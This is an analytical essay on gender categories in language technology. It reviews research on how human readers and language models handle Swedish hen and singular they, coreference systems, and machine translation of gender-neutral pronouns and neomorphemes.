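How much harm a label does depends on how people use it. Some researchers have proposed gender recognition for toilet doors that would alert staff when someone of the "wrong" gender goes in. If the program misclassified a transgender woman, she could face questions or the police. Other harms are less dramatic, and Keyes cites research linking misgendering by people to lower self-esteem. The folk view can also hurt cisgender people. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*,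 mention women who cannot or do not want to become pregnant but live in a culture that equates womanhood with being able to conceive.

Accurate records can also cause harm. A database that correctly records a woman's sex at birth as male may reveal to her employer that she is transgender.

The claim that coding maintains the categories is more ambitious. West and Zimmerman describe a loop in which people create differences between women and men, come to see them as natural, and then use them to justify how society is organised. Software could become part of this loop if, for example, a company read the blog study and built a writing assistant that suggested more personal phrasing to women. If women accepted the suggestions, the next study would find a bigger gap. This is plausible, but *Doing Gender* and *Gender Trouble* are too old to offer evidence about such software.

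Keyes describes a more modest mechanism that is easier to check. An architect who installs two-gender recognition on toilet doors has a reason not to plan a gender-neutral toilet, where the system would be useless. Two-gender research tools limit studies in the same way. Devinney later argued in a thesis that even researchers trying to correct gender bias contribute to the erasure of non-binary people.

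Devinney and colleagues argue that using only two genders rejects non-binary gender whatever the reason, even when researchers do it for compatibility and say they intend no rejection. This seems an unfair account of those researchers' beliefs, but it is right about the practical result.

### The case for two categories

Many defenders of two categories classify people by sex, not gender. In *Is Sex Binary?* (2018), the philosopher Alex Byrne argues that an animal is female if it has developed some way towards producing large sex cells (eggs), and male if it has developed some way towards producing small ones (sperm). Humans have no third kind of sex cell, so on this account there is no third sex. Byrne accepts that a very few people may be hard to classify, but says this does not make them a further sex. In *Are Women Adult Human Females?* (2020), he argues that they are, which would make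 being a woman a matter of sex as well.

A reply based on Fausto-Sterling's work is that sex cells are only one of several traits people call sex. Biologists have a good reason to define sex by sex cells, because the same definition works for birds and many plants, but a doctor choosing a dose may care more about hormones or body weight. Byrne and Fausto-Sterling could agree about every particular body and still disagree about what "sex" should mean. Whether "woman" names a sex or a social position is also largely a question of definition, though the answer can affect people's legal rights.

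Even if Byrne is right, his argument gives little support to most of the gender coding in language technology. A program that looks up the name Alex has no information about Alex's sex cells and doesn't need any. It needs a pronoun to write a correct sentence about Alex, and somebody who accepts Byrne's definition of sex can still record that Alex uses "they".

The case for recording sex is stronger in official statistics. In 2025 the UK government published a review, led by the sociologist Alice Sullivan, of how public bodies collect data on sex and gender. The Sullivan Review recommends that public bodies collect data on sex by default and ask about gender identity in a separate question. When one question mixes the two, it is unclear what the answers measure and hard to compare them over time. This affects the figures for small groups most. If police record 400 men and 20 women for a rare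 offence, moving five people from the men's total to the women's lowers the men's figure by about 1% and raises the women's by 25%.

One reply is that sex is not always the relevant variable. Discrimination against women by an employer, for example, depends on whom the employer takes to be a woman, which West and Zimmerman call sex category. Another is that a question about sex at birth can expose transgender people, so whoever asks it needs a good reason and secure records. These replies limit when to ask about sex, but they don't show that the answers are useless. The Sullivan Review also doesn't support mixing sex and gender in a single field, or guessing either from a name. On that point it is closer to Keyes than one might expect from the wider political argument.

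Two categories can also be defended on practical grounds, because some questions are about only two groups. A researcher who asks whether newspapers quote men more often than women doesn't need to count anyone else. Devinney and colleagues largely accept this. They praise a study of Wikipedia article titles that explained why it covered only men and women and kept returning to the question of non-binary people. They also note that a two-gender model can include transgender men and women, although few of the papers they read did so. The main requirement is to describe the result accurately. A study can reasonably report that women used "I" more often than men in the blogs it examined, but that finding doesn't establish that gender affects writing style.

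Several questions about the blog study are factual, and researchers could investigate them. They could ask the bloggers whether the labels match how they describe themselves. To find out whether the gap follows sex or gender identity, they would need to ask about both and include enough transgender bloggers to tell the two apart, since sex and gender identity coincide for nearly everyone else. Testing whether labelling people changes how they write would take an experiment, such as giving a random half of the bloggers writing suggestions based on their gender.

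### The trouble with a third box

Some critics of the binary also object to adding "other" to "man" and "woman". One problem is that this category groups together people with little in common. It may include people with no gender, people whose gender changes, and people who dislike the question. When a program sorts text, the category can fill with whatever is left over, such as the mixed groups in Devinney and colleagues' news project.

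Suppose 60 of the bloggers choose "other". Half of them keep diaries and use "I" 65 times per 1,000 words, and half write about politics and use it 25 times. Their average is 45, the same as the men's. The researcher might report that non-binary people write like men, although none of the 60 uses "I" at that rate.

Hobbs (2025), in *Theories of “Sexuality” in Natural Language Processing Bias Research*, discusses a similar problem with "LGBTQ", a label under which researchers sometimes combine results for many gender and sexual identities. Hobbs accepts that a combined result can support valid conclusions about bias, though it may not show how each identity fares. Similarly, a result for "other" can show that a program works badly for people outside the two main categories, but a researcher would need finer groups to find out why.

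The deeper objection is that adding a third category leaves the idea behind the categories unchanged. Butler raises a version of this objection against the French writer Monique Wittig, who at times presents the lesbian as a third gender that escapes the division into two. Butler argues that Wittig still assumes a person who exists before gender and is free to shed it, the same assumption that makes gender look like a property people have. Calado argues that in NLP, binary thinking also shows in the habit of treating bias as simply present or absent, which a test with three genders can still do.

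These are reasons to offer more than "other", but they don't make "other" worse than a forced choice. A form with only two options makes non-binary people give a false answer or abandon the form, and nobody can recover the true answer. A write-in box records it. Researchers can then combine the answers to check whether a program fails non-binary people in general, and separate them to check whether it treats people with no gender differently from people whose gender changes.

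A write-in box does not resolve Butler's objection, because people still have to name a gender as if it were a fixed property, and no form could avoid that entirely. Butler's theory gives reasons to distrust any gender field, but little help in choosing between two options, three options and a blank line, which depends on what the data is for. Software that only has to write about someone may not need a gender field at all, because asking which pronouns the person uses is more direct.

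## Can language software parse hen and singular they as readers do?

Parsing a sentence means working out what each word in it does. For a pronoun, this mostly means finding the person it refers to. Critics of *hen* have said that readers find it hard to process, and researchers have asked whether software has difficulty with it too. In Swedish, readers and software can be compared fairly directly, because people and a language model have been given the same sentences.

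### How people read these pronouns

In *Are New Gender-Neutral Pronouns Difficult to Process in Reading?*, Vergoossen, Pärnamets and colleagues (2020) tracked the eye movements of 120 students as they read 48 pairs of short Swedish sentences. One pair was "The architect signed the contract. Hen looked forward to starting the new job." Other pairs used *hon* or *han*. Readers who have trouble connecting a pronoun to a person tend to look at the pronoun longer, slow down on the next few words, or go back to the noun.

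*Hen* slowed readers down only on the next three words, which took 43 milliseconds longer to read than the three words after *hon* or *han*. The delay was about 6% of the time spent on those three words and 0.86% of the roughly five seconds it took to read the average sentence pair. Readers answered the comprehension questions as well with *hen* as with *hon* or *han*.

Vergoossen and colleagues found that readers spent longer on the words following *hen* when the pronoun came after a neutral noun such as "person" (720 milliseconds) than after a gendered one such as "queen" (680 milliseconds), the opposite of what the researchers had expected. People who rarely or never came across *hen* slowed down no more than the others, so lack of practice doesn't explain the delay. The participants were mostly young and liked the pronoun, so older or more hostile readers might find it harder.

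*Distinct ERP signatures for singular "they" and gender violations* (Morris, Snedeker and Prasad, 2026) reviews earlier experiments showing that how easily people read English singular "they" depends largely on whether it refers to a particular person. People read sentences such as "Every policeman thought that they were the winner", where "they" means no policeman in particular, as quickly as the version with "he". Readers often slow down when "they" refers to a specific person whose gender seems clear, such as "the man" or "the sister".

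Morris and colleagues then recorded electrical brain activity while people very familiar with singular "they" listened to sentences. Mismatches such as "John … herself" and "every woman … himself" produced known signs of difficulty. After "every woman", "themselves" produced much the same response as "herself". After a name like John, the response to "themselves" fell between the responses to a matching and a mismatching pronoun. Even people used to singular "they" apparently find it a little unexpected with a gendered name, though less so than the wrong gendered pronoun.

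### Perplexity in three languages

In *How Conservative are Language Models?*, Brandl, Cui and Søgaard (2022) tested a Swedish version of BERT on 384 sentence pairs from the Swedish eye-tracking study. They also translated the pairs into English and Danish with Google Translate, corrected the results by hand, and tested a BERT model for each language. The English versions used *she* or *he*, singular *they*, or *xe*. The Danish ones used *hun* or *han*, *de* (they), or the coined pronoun *høn*.

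Their main measure was perplexity. For a text of N words, it is

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

where p₁ is the probability the model assigns to the first word, p₂ the probability of the second, and so on. BERT is a masked model, so each probability depends on the words on both sides. If every word has a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5, as if the model were choosing among five equally likely words each time.

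One improbable word can noticeably raise the perplexity of a short text. Suppose changing the pronoun in a ten-word text lowers that word's probability from 0.2 to 0.002, while the other nine probabilities stay the same. The product of the ten inverse probabilities becomes 100 times larger. Perplexity is the tenth root of that product, so it rises by a factor of 100^(1/10), or about 1.58.

Brandl and colleagues set the perplexity of the sentences with "she" or "he" to 1 in each language and reported the other sentences' perplexity relative to that.

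| Language | Pronoun | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| English | they | 1.49 |
| English | xe | 2.37 |
| Danish | de | 1.21 |
| Danish | høn | 3.35 |
| Swedish | hen | 1.80 |

All five increases are statistically significant. If the Swedish texts had ten words each and only the pronoun's probability changed, a factor of 1.80 would mean that *hen* was about 360 times less probable than *hon* or *han*. This is only a rough guide, because a new pronoun can also change the probabilities of the words around it.

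The increase shows that the models gave these pronouns a low probability, but not that they misinterpreted them. A rare word can have a low probability and still be clear. Brandl and colleagues nonetheless describe a "sharp contrast" between the models and human readers. They say that *hen* caused readers no extra difficulty, but it did cause a little.

The two results are also on different scales. Many studies have found that reading time rises with a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, according to *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024). Because the scale is logarithmic, surprisal rises only twice as much when a word becomes 100 times less probable as when it becomes ten times less probable. A large fall in probability could therefore go with a small delay, so an 80% rise in perplexity and a 0.86% rise in reading time don't necessarily conflict.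 Brandl and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the model's perplexity and the readers' eye movements. They suggest this may be because the data covered only two words in each pair, the noun and the pronoun.

### Attention and inference

Brandl and colleagues also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each word's representation draws on the other words. They used a measure called attention flow, which treats these weights as the capacities of pipes running through the model's layers and calculates how much can flow between two words. In the Swedish model's middle and top layers, sentences with higher perplexity tended to have more flow between the pronoun and the noun. The correlation was 0.72 for *hen* and 0.65 for *hon* and *han*. They write in the abstract that gender-neutral pronouns are associated with "more dispersed attention patterns", but these correlations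 don't measure how widely attention is spread.

Another of their results suggests that the Swedish model used the surrounding words to identify *hen* as a pronoun, even though it rarely predicted the word. In the first layer, the vector for *hen* was no more like those for *hon* and *han* than the vector for *bok* ("book") was. By the middle layer, the vector for *hen* had moved close to those for the other two pronouns, and it stayed there in the top layer.

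The pronouns made little difference to natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With *hen*, the accuracy of two multilingual models fell from 71.9% to 71.1% and from 78.8% to 78.6%. Replacing full stops with exclamation marks changed the results by about as much. The exception was Danish *høn*, which lowered one model's accuracy by almost five percentage points. These questions are a weak test because most of them can probably be answered without knowing whom the pronoun refers to.

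### Finding the right person

Coreference resolution is a better test. In the sentence "The paramedics tried to help Riley even though they were already dead," a coreference system first finds the words that might refer to people, which are "the paramedics", "Riley" and "they". It then scores the possible links between them and groups the words that likely refer to the same person or people. "They" refers to Riley here, because dead paramedics could not have tried to help. A system that treats "they" as plural will link it to the paramedics, and a program that extracts facts from the text might then record that the paramedics died instead of Riley.

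The sentence comes from *Recognition of They/Them as Singular Personal Pronouns in Coreference Resolution* (Baumler and Rudinger, 2022). Baumler and Rudinger paired it with a version that ends "even though they knew it was too late", in which "they" means the paramedics. They wrote 4,077 templates of this kind, filled them with 15 names and tested five systems. In a third version, "someone" replaced the name. The table gives the percentage of pronouns that each system linked correctly.

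| System | Named person | "Someone" | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-End | 0.8% | 41.6% | 98.4% |
| Clark and Manning | 1.0% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Hugging Face | 1.3% | 2.0% | 98.8% |
| BERT | 14.5% | 61.8% | 84.6% |
| SpanBERT | 6.7% | 49.0% | 92.4% |

A program that always chose the group would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the last, and the first three systems come close to those scores for named people. The sentences were not especially hard, since a fluent English speaker resolved 96 of a sample of 100 correctly.

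Baumler and Rudinger blame the training data. All five systems learned coreference from OntoNotes, which includes a lot of news and magazine text. The researchers checked 100 of its sentences containing "they" or "them" and found none in which the word referred to a single named person. BERT and SpanBERT had also been trained on Wikipedia, which by 2017 allowed singular "they", and this may be why they did better. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the training data.

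Brandl and colleagues tested a coreference system, NeuralCoref, on sentences that contain no group for *they* to refer to. The sentences came from Winogender, a popular test set from 2018, and include "The cashier told the customer that their card was declined". NeuralCoref linked 43.8% of the pronouns correctly with *he*, 42.9% with *she*, 27.9% with *they* and none with *xe*, which it usually didn't link to anything. Scores can fall below 50% even with two candidates because the system can leave a pronoun unlinked. A Danish system's performance dropped much less on ordinary Danish text. Its F1 score, which combines missed links and wrong ones, fell from 0.64 to 0.63 with *de* and 0.62 with *høn*.

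Winogender has some flaws as a test of pronouns. Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) point out in *WinoPron* that 17% of Winogender's 120 templates need a different verb form with singular *they*. The templates are also unevenly divided among grammatical forms, as 89 use subject forms such as *he* and only 4 use object forms such as *him*. *WinoPron* corrects these problems and adds 240 templates, for a total of 360 divided equally among subject, object and possessive forms. It fills each one with *he*, *she*, *they* and *xe*.

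Two specialised coreference systems did well with *he* and *she*, but performed close to chance with *they* and far below chance with *xe*. FLAN-T5, a general language model trained to follow instructions, did about equally well with all four pronouns. Gautam and colleagues suggest that its training on coreference questions may have helped. Model size also mattered, since the smallest versions did no better than chance with any pronoun.

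A system can have the same average accuracy with each pronoun and still answer inconsistently. The second-largest FLAN-T5 resolved only 55.3% of the templates correctly with all four pronouns. Every system did worse with object forms. The same FLAN-T5 got 94.3% right with subject forms and 81.9% with object forms, perhaps partly because *him* is about half as common as *he* in training text. The smaller SpanBERT linked *them* to a manager too often and *their* too rarely. A test that uses only one form of a pronoun can therefore be misleading about how a system handles the other forms.

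### Removing gender cues

Human readers also rely on gender to decide whom a pronoun refers to. Cao and Daumé tested how much, using Wikipedia passages that contained a pronoun and two names it could refer to. They hid clues to gender in four ways:

- replacing *he* and *she* with *they*, *xey* or *ze*
- replacing full names with an initial and a surname
- replacing words like "sister" with words like "sibling"
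- deleting titles like "Mrs."

Cao and Daumé asked paid online workers and five coreference systems to choose the right name in passages with gender cues hidden. In one passage, Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt, the younger sister of Lyndon B. Johnson, became M. Booth, the younger sibling of T. Schneider. Both groups did much worse without *he* and *she*, and the systems were less accurate than the people throughout. Hiding the names also made the task harder for people, while hiding gendered nouns and titles made little difference. But only 49% of the passages had a gendered noun and 3% had a title, so the experiment provides little evidence about either.

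Cao and Daumé conclude that people and systems rely heavily on gender, and especially on stereotypes. The claim about gender seems right. But replacing *she* with *they* or *xey* hides a gender and also introduces a word that could be plural or may be unfamiliar to the reader, and either could lower accuracy without any stereotype being involved. Matching *she* to Rebekah and not to Lyndon is also a sensible use of the evidence in an ordinary passage. This method fails when the text doesn't supply that evidence or when a person's name and pronoun don't match in the expected way.

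### Texts about non-binary people

Constructed sentences let researchers easily change one word at a time, but few people write like that. Cao and Daumé therefore also collected GICoref, a set of 95 real documents including Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals and fan fiction. Of the pronouns, 35% were *they*, 27% *he*, 20% *she* and 18% neopronouns. Some people in these texts change their name or pronouns partway through.

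The best of the five systems had an F1 score of about 34% on fan fiction. The Stanford system scored 34%, compared with 60% on a standard test. Pronouns probably don't explain the whole gap, because fan fiction differs from the standard test's texts in many other ways.

Cao and Daumé measured how often the systems recognised that a pronoun referred to someone, whether or not they linked it to the right person. The systems recognised at least 95% of the uses of *he* and *she*, about 90% of *they* and only about 13% of the neopronouns. Two systems recognised no neopronouns. A system that misses *xyr* cannot link it to the right person, however well it handles the rest of the sentence.

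Swedish software has had a similar problem with *hen*. A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, pronoun or other type, and other programs often rely on those labels. In *Computer, enhence*, Björklund and Devinney (2023) found that Swedish taggers routinely failed to label *hen* as a pronoun years after it had entered the dictionary. The failures came from missing examples and were fairly easy to correct. Small changes to a tagger's vocabulary files fixed much of the problem. Retraining with a few hundred examples raised its accuracy on *hen* to the level for *hon* and *han*, and also improved a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on each other.

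### Newer models

Almost all of these results are for older systems. Cao and Daumé tested systems built between 2010 and 2017, Baumler and Rudinger tested systems built between 2016 and 2020, and BERT dates from 2018. No known study has rerun the *hen* perplexity test, GICoref or Baumler and Rudinger's test on models from 2025 or 2026.

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, the closest recent study, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people and more than 40 language model set-ups to classify each *they* in 174 Reddit comments as plural, generic or about one specific person. The best model set-up, Kimi K3 with web search, was right 94.5% of the time. A majority vote among 48 of the people was right 86.2% of the time, and only one person did better than Kimi K3, with 95.7%.

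This is a big change from systems that almost always took *they* as plural. Kimi K3 made no mistakes with a group. It was less accurate with a specific person, but no worse than the average of the 20 best-performing participants whom Hartmann selected for comparison.

The human scores probably understate how well people understand *they*. Some participants were inattentive, and the instructions classed "everyone" as plural, a rule many of them reasonably ignored. Hartmann also left out truly ambiguous comments. The category for specific people includes both people known to be non-binary and people whose gender the reader doesn't know, such as a lawyer, so the result doesn't show how the models did with non-binary people in particular.

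Opening the surrounding Reddit discussion didn't always help. In one set-up, GPT-5 was correct about 94% of the time when it relied on the comment alone and 84% when it opened the discussion. It may have opened the discussion more often for harder comments, but Hartmann also found that it did better overall without access to the discussions. The extra text mentions more people, so a pronoun has more possible referents.

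Newer models have also improved on related tasks. *Do They Understand Them?* tested models in 2025 and found that, for almost every neopronoun, two of them, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, chose the right form more than 95% of the time when told which neopronoun a person used. The task didn't require them to find the person in a long text. Hartmann notes that specialised coreference systems beat language models in a 2025 competition covering many languages, so some of the older weaknesses may survive in software that people still use.

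### Could software slow the spread of a pronoun?

Brandl and colleagues call the models conservative and argue that this "may limit widespread adoption of gender-neutral pronouns". That could happen because a model that gives *hen* a low probability will seldom write it unless asked, so people who read a lot of machine-written text will see it less often. Software could also discourage writers directly, as in Cao and Daumé's example of a grammar checker that marks *hirself* as an error each time an author uses it in a third-person autobiography.

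As an example with invented numbers, suppose Swedes use *hen* in 10% of the places where it would fit, and a model uses it in 1%. If the model writes half of all new text, *hen* will appear in only 5.5% of those places. A model trained on this text would have fewer examples of *hen* to learn from than one trained on the same amount of human writing, even if nobody opposed the pronoun.

Brandl and colleagues measured how models respond to pronouns, but didn't test whether using the models changes how people write. The perplexity result is relevant to what a model writes by default, but it is weak evidence of what the model will write when a user asks for *hen* or has already used it.

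The history of *hen* suggests that resistance alone doesn't stop a pronoun from spreading. In 2012 one of Sweden's largest newspapers barred it from news reports and the Language Council of Sweden advised against it, according to *Introducing a gender-neutral pronoun in a natural gender language*. According to *What do they mean?*, people reported rarely using it in 2013 and 2014, but use had risen by 2015. Jäggi and colleagues describe a dramatic increase since then, especially among young people. But a newspaper's policy affects its own journalists, while a writing assistant can influence millions of people as they choose each word. *Hen* also became established before chatbots were common, so its success doesn't show that a new pronoun would spread as easily now.

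If language models avoid a pronoun, people may use it less. This risk is probably greater for *xe* and *høn* than for *hen* or *they*, because fewer people write the rarer pronouns and so offset the models' avoidance. *They* is already very common, and a model trained on enough recent Swedish text will have many examples of *hen*. An experiment could measure the effect by giving some writers an assistant that suggests *hen* as often as people use it and others an assistant that rarely suggests it, then comparing how often each group uses *hen* when writing later without help.

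## What happens to hän, hen and singular they in machine translation?

Even if a translation program interprets a pronoun correctly, it must replace it with words from another language, and those words may indicate more about gender than the original did.

The Finnish sentence *Hän on insinööri* means that someone is an engineer. *Hän* doesn't indicate gender, but an English sentence normally needs a subject, so the translation will probably begin with "he", "she" or "they". A translation system chooses by probability, much as a language model does. If it has learned from texts in which most engineers are men, it might give "he" a probability of 0.7, "she" 0.25 and "they" 0.05. A system that always writes the most probable word would then use "he" every time it translates this sentence. With *sairaanhoitaja* ("nurse"), the same procedure might always produce "she".

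The reverse problem arises when a system translates the English "They are tired", about one person, into Italian. Standard Italian uses *È stanco* for a man and *È stanca* for a woman, so the translation can omit the pronoun but still needs a gendered adjective ending. French marks gender in both the pronoun and the adjective (*il est fatigué*, *elle est fatiguée*). In German, the adjective *müde* stays the same, but the pronoun has to be *er* or *sie*.

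A system can avoid guessing a person's gender in several ways. It can use a neutral pronoun, as in "They are an engineer", although some readers may take this to mean that the engineer is non-binary, which *hän* does not imply. It can rephrase the sentence as "This person is an engineer", which implies no gender but sounds stiff. Or it can show several translations and let the user choose. By 2023 Google Translate and Microsoft's Bing did this for some short sentences, according to *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* (2023), but offered only a masculine and a feminine version.

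### Translating into English

The figures for Finnish are old. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018) put sentences about occupations through Google Translate. Of the translations from Finnish, 56.6% had a masculine pronoun, 34.4% a feminine one and none a neutral one; in the rest, the researchers could not identify a pronoun. Of those from Estonian, a closely related language that also has one pronoun for everyone, 72.2% had a masculine pronoun and 17.4% a feminine one. The choice often followed stereotypes. In *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2020), the Hungarian pronoun *ő* became "he" in "he is strong" and "she" in "she cooks".

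A neutral pronoun in the output doesn't always mean that the system avoided guessing a person's gender. When Gupta and colleagues tested Google Translate on Hindi, it used "they" or another neutral word in 87% of sentences with a polite pronoun and only 14% of those with an impolite one. Neither pronoun marks gender, but the polite one, *ve*, is often plural in modern Hindi, so Google Translate probably treated it as plural.

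The closest measurement for *hen* comes from Danish, which has a pronoun with the same spelling. In *What about em?*, Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023) used Google Translate, Bing and DeepL to translate 48 Danish sentences containing *han* (he), *hun* (she) or *hen* into English. An English speaker judged 75% of the translations from *han* and *hun* grammatical, and 71% of those from *hen*. But *hen* never became "they", and in about 72% of cases it became "he". The sample is small, but the result shows that grammaticality is a poor guide to whether a translation keeps the gender of the original, since "He was happy" is grammatical even when it misgenders a person whose pronoun is *hen*.

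Translating *hen* as "he" is a worse error than translating *hän* as "he". *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2023) accepts "he", "she" and "they" as translations of a pronoun like *hän* when there is no further context. Its test set has 1,250 to 1,850 sentences for each of Finnish, Hungarian, Turkish and Persian, with feminine, masculine and, where possible, neutral English versions.

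Offering every version of a translation is simple when the only gendered words are pronouns and everyone gets the same gender. If two people's genders can differ, "She gave him her umbrella" has nine versions, because each person can be *she*, *he* or *they*. A sentence about three people would have 27. The neutral version, "They gave them their umbrella", is also harder to follow than the original.

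A program must also keep any gender that the source specifies. Rarrick and colleagues give the example of the Turkish word *kardeş*, which means a brother or sister. If a system has translated it as "sister", "brother" and "sibling" are equally possible. But *kız kardeş* can only mean a sister, so "sister" must stay, along with any "she" that refers to her. The program therefore has to match each English noun with its Turkish original and work out whom each pronoun refers to. It also needs enough context, because a single sentence may not show that *hän* refers to somebody's mother.

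### Neopronouns and they in commercial translators

Lauscher and colleagues also used the same three services to translate 164 English sentences into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian (DeepL did not offer Farsi). The sentences used eight pronoun sets, including *he*, *she*, *they*, *xe* and *ey*, and rarer sets built from a noun, an emoji or a number. Native speakers then judged whether each translation was grammatical, whether it kept the meaning apart from the pronoun, and whether it kept the pronoun's meaning too.

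Only half of the Italian translations from *they* were grammatical. Across all five languages, grammaticality fell by up to 16 percentage points compared with *he* and *she*, depending on the pronoun set. The share of translations that kept the whole meaning, including the pronoun, fell by up to 47 points, and the share that kept the meaning apart from the pronoun fell by up to 13. So most errors involved the pronoun itself, but some affected the rest of the sentence. DeepL, Google and Bing often copied *xe* and *ey* into the translation unchanged, and sometimes treated a neopronoun as a name. "Olivia found eir ring" became *Olivia fand einen Eir-Ring*, as if "Eir" were a kind of ring.

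Copying a neopronoun unchanged can be correct, since some people want to keep their pronoun in every language. When the services translated *xe* or *ey* instead, they produced a gendered pronoun 56% of the time.

*They* did better on this measure, with neutral pronouns in 65% of cases. However, this figure covers only translations that used an existing singular pronoun, so it excludes any in which a service translated *they* as plural. Some of the neutral results may also be due more to the target language's grammar than to the translator. For example, French *son téléphone* can mean his, her or their phone, because *son* agrees with the phone, not its owner.

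One of the German translations assigns genders to two people whose genders the English does not give. The English sentence is about an attendant who did not want to fight with a guard and "gave them flowers". The German is grammatical, but it makes the attendant a woman (*Wärterin*) and the guard, who receives the flowers, a man (*ihm*).

### Neutral wording

Instead of looking for a neutral pronoun, a translator can choose words that reveal no gender. Italian *i miei colleghi* ("my colleagues") is masculine, but *le persone con cui lavoro* ("the people I work with") can refer to anyone. (*Persone* is grammatically feminine whoever it refers to, like French *personne*.)

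*Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* introduced GeNTE, a test of this skill with 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament and their Italian translations. In half of them, the English leaves a person's gender open, and a good translation should too. In the other half, the English gives a gender, for example with "Mrs" or "him", and the translation should keep it. Without this second half, a system could score well by removing gender everywhere. The Parliament's own translations used gendered Italian for 97.2% of all the sentences, so professional translators had to write neutral versions for the test.

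*A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (Savoldi, Piergentili and colleagues, 2024) compared a language model, GPT-4, with two commercial translators, DeepL and Amazon Translate, on the first half of GeNTE. Three Italian speakers checked 200 translations from each system. With an ordinary request to translate, all three systems produced only about 3% neutral or partly neutral translations, mostly because a literal translation happened to contain no gendered word.

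GPT-4 improved greatly when the prompt included three examples of neutral translation. Depending on the prompt, about 65–70% of its translations were then fully neutral and about another 15% were partly neutral. It did nearly as well when the examples contained none of the gendered terms in the test, so it wasn't just copying the examples. DeepL and Amazon were slightly better at ordinary translation, but only GPT-4 received the new instructions.

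Neutral translations can still be poor. In the best set-ups, the raters found just over 60% of GPT-4's neutral wordings fully acceptable, so perhaps two in five of all its translations were both fully neutral and fully acceptable. GPT-4 turned "journalists" into "people who work in journalism", which is clumsy and could also include a newspaper's accountant. The raters agreed almost perfectly on which translations were neutral, but only moderately on which were acceptable.

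Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, extended GeNTE, which covered Italian, to Spanish, German and Greek. The new test, mGeNTE, has 1,500 sentences for each of the four languages. They used it to test five open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first had to label the English sentence "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it accordingly.

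The models usually chose the right label and translated the gendered sentences well, but they were much less reliable at neutral translation, especially into Italian and Greek. After writing "neutral", a model often used a masculine or feminine form anyway. In many cases the label and the translation agreed less often than they would have by chance. The largest model, Qwen 2.5 72B, did best overall.

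An analysis of Qwen suggests why the label helped so little. The label had about the same influence on gendered translations as on neutral ones. The model's choice of label also seems to have depended mainly on whether words such as "he" or "her" were present, and detecting those is much easier than finding a natural way to rewrite a sentence. The scoring was also strict, because one gendered word made a whole translation count as gendered.

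### New endings and pronouns

Neutral wording does not show a person's gender. Some non-binary people prefer a form that shows they are neither a man nor a woman, so Italian speakers have proposed new endings. One system replaces each masculine or feminine ending with an asterisk, so "my friends" becomes *l\* mie\* amic\**. Another uses the letter ə (schwa) in the singular and a different letter in the plural.

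Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models*, built a test called Neo-GATE to see whether language models could use these endings. It has 841 English sentences, whose Italian translations contain 2,479 words that need a new ending. The main score is the product of two shares:

score = (expected words that appear in any form ÷ all expected words) × (those with the new ending ÷ those that appear in any form)

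Given only a description of the asterisk system, GPT-4 produced 57.1% of the expected words in some form, and 74.6% of those had the asterisk, for a score of about 43% (0.571 × 0.746). GPT-4 achieved the best result on the test, 58.8%, with the schwa system after seeing eight examples. Mixtral, an open-weight model, reached 49.0%. Without examples, Tower, a model built for translation, wrote fluent Italian but never used the new endings, so it scored zero. The score probably understates how well a model did, since a good synonym for an expected word counts as missing.

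The models also added the new endings to words that shouldn't have them. When translating "I hope the shaman can help us", Mixtral correctly used a schwa in the word for "shaman" but also changed *spero* ("I hope") to *sperə*, even though the final *-o* marks the first person, not a masculine speaker. GPT-4 also made many such errors, so a user would have to check its text word by word.

*FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) presents 806 sentences about people in 62 occupations, each with a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive French translation. The inclusive versions use forms such as *iel* for "they" and *un.e* for "a". Jourdan and colleagues asked four models to translate the sentences, first with a plain request and then with two added instructions. One told the model that it had no gender bias and was LGBTQ-friendly, and the other listed inclusive French forms. The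 table shows how many of the 806 translations contained any inclusive form.

| Model | Plain request | Both instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 86 |

Even the best result is under 11%, but the test is harsher than it looks. For each occupation, five of the 13 English sentences give no clue to gender, so 310 of the 806 sentences don't indicate that Jourdan and colleagues wanted an inclusive form. If all 86 successes came from the other 496 sentences, the success rate on those would be about 17%. The second instruction also told the models to use inclusive forms "only if explicitly requested", and nothing else in the prompt requested them. A neutral rewording without a special form would also count as a failure.

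In 246 of the English sentences in the same test, "they" refers to one person. Gemma 2 2B mostly translated it as a plural, usually *ils*, and still did so nearly half the time with instructions. This is harder to excuse than the previous result because only a few of the sentences are ambiguous, and the model misread the English before French grammar became a problem. Newer models may make this mistake less often, since the best one did well in Hartmann's test.

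By default, language models have done no better than the older commercial translators. Unlike those translators, they can follow instructions to use neutral wording, and GPT-4 did this fairly well when translating into Italian. The models in the two 2025 studies date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what the newest models can do when asked. The scores are more relevant to default behavior, because a better model doesn't necessarily choose neutral wording unprompted.

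### Is there a right answer to aim for?

One defence of these systems is that they can't be expected to use neutral forms that speakers haven't agreed on. French writers use *enseignant.e*, *enseignant/e*, *enseignant-e* and *enseignantE* for a teacher of any gender. They also use different neutral pronouns, including *iel*, *al* and *ul*, although the dictionary Le Robert now lists *iel*. Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) note in *GRUFF* that German has no consensus on which neopronouns go with which neutral nouns.

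This is a fair defence of a system that doesn't use *iel* unless asked. It doesn't justify reading singular "they" as plural, or translating *hen* as "he" when English has "they". It also doesn't rule out neutral wording, which uses only existing words.

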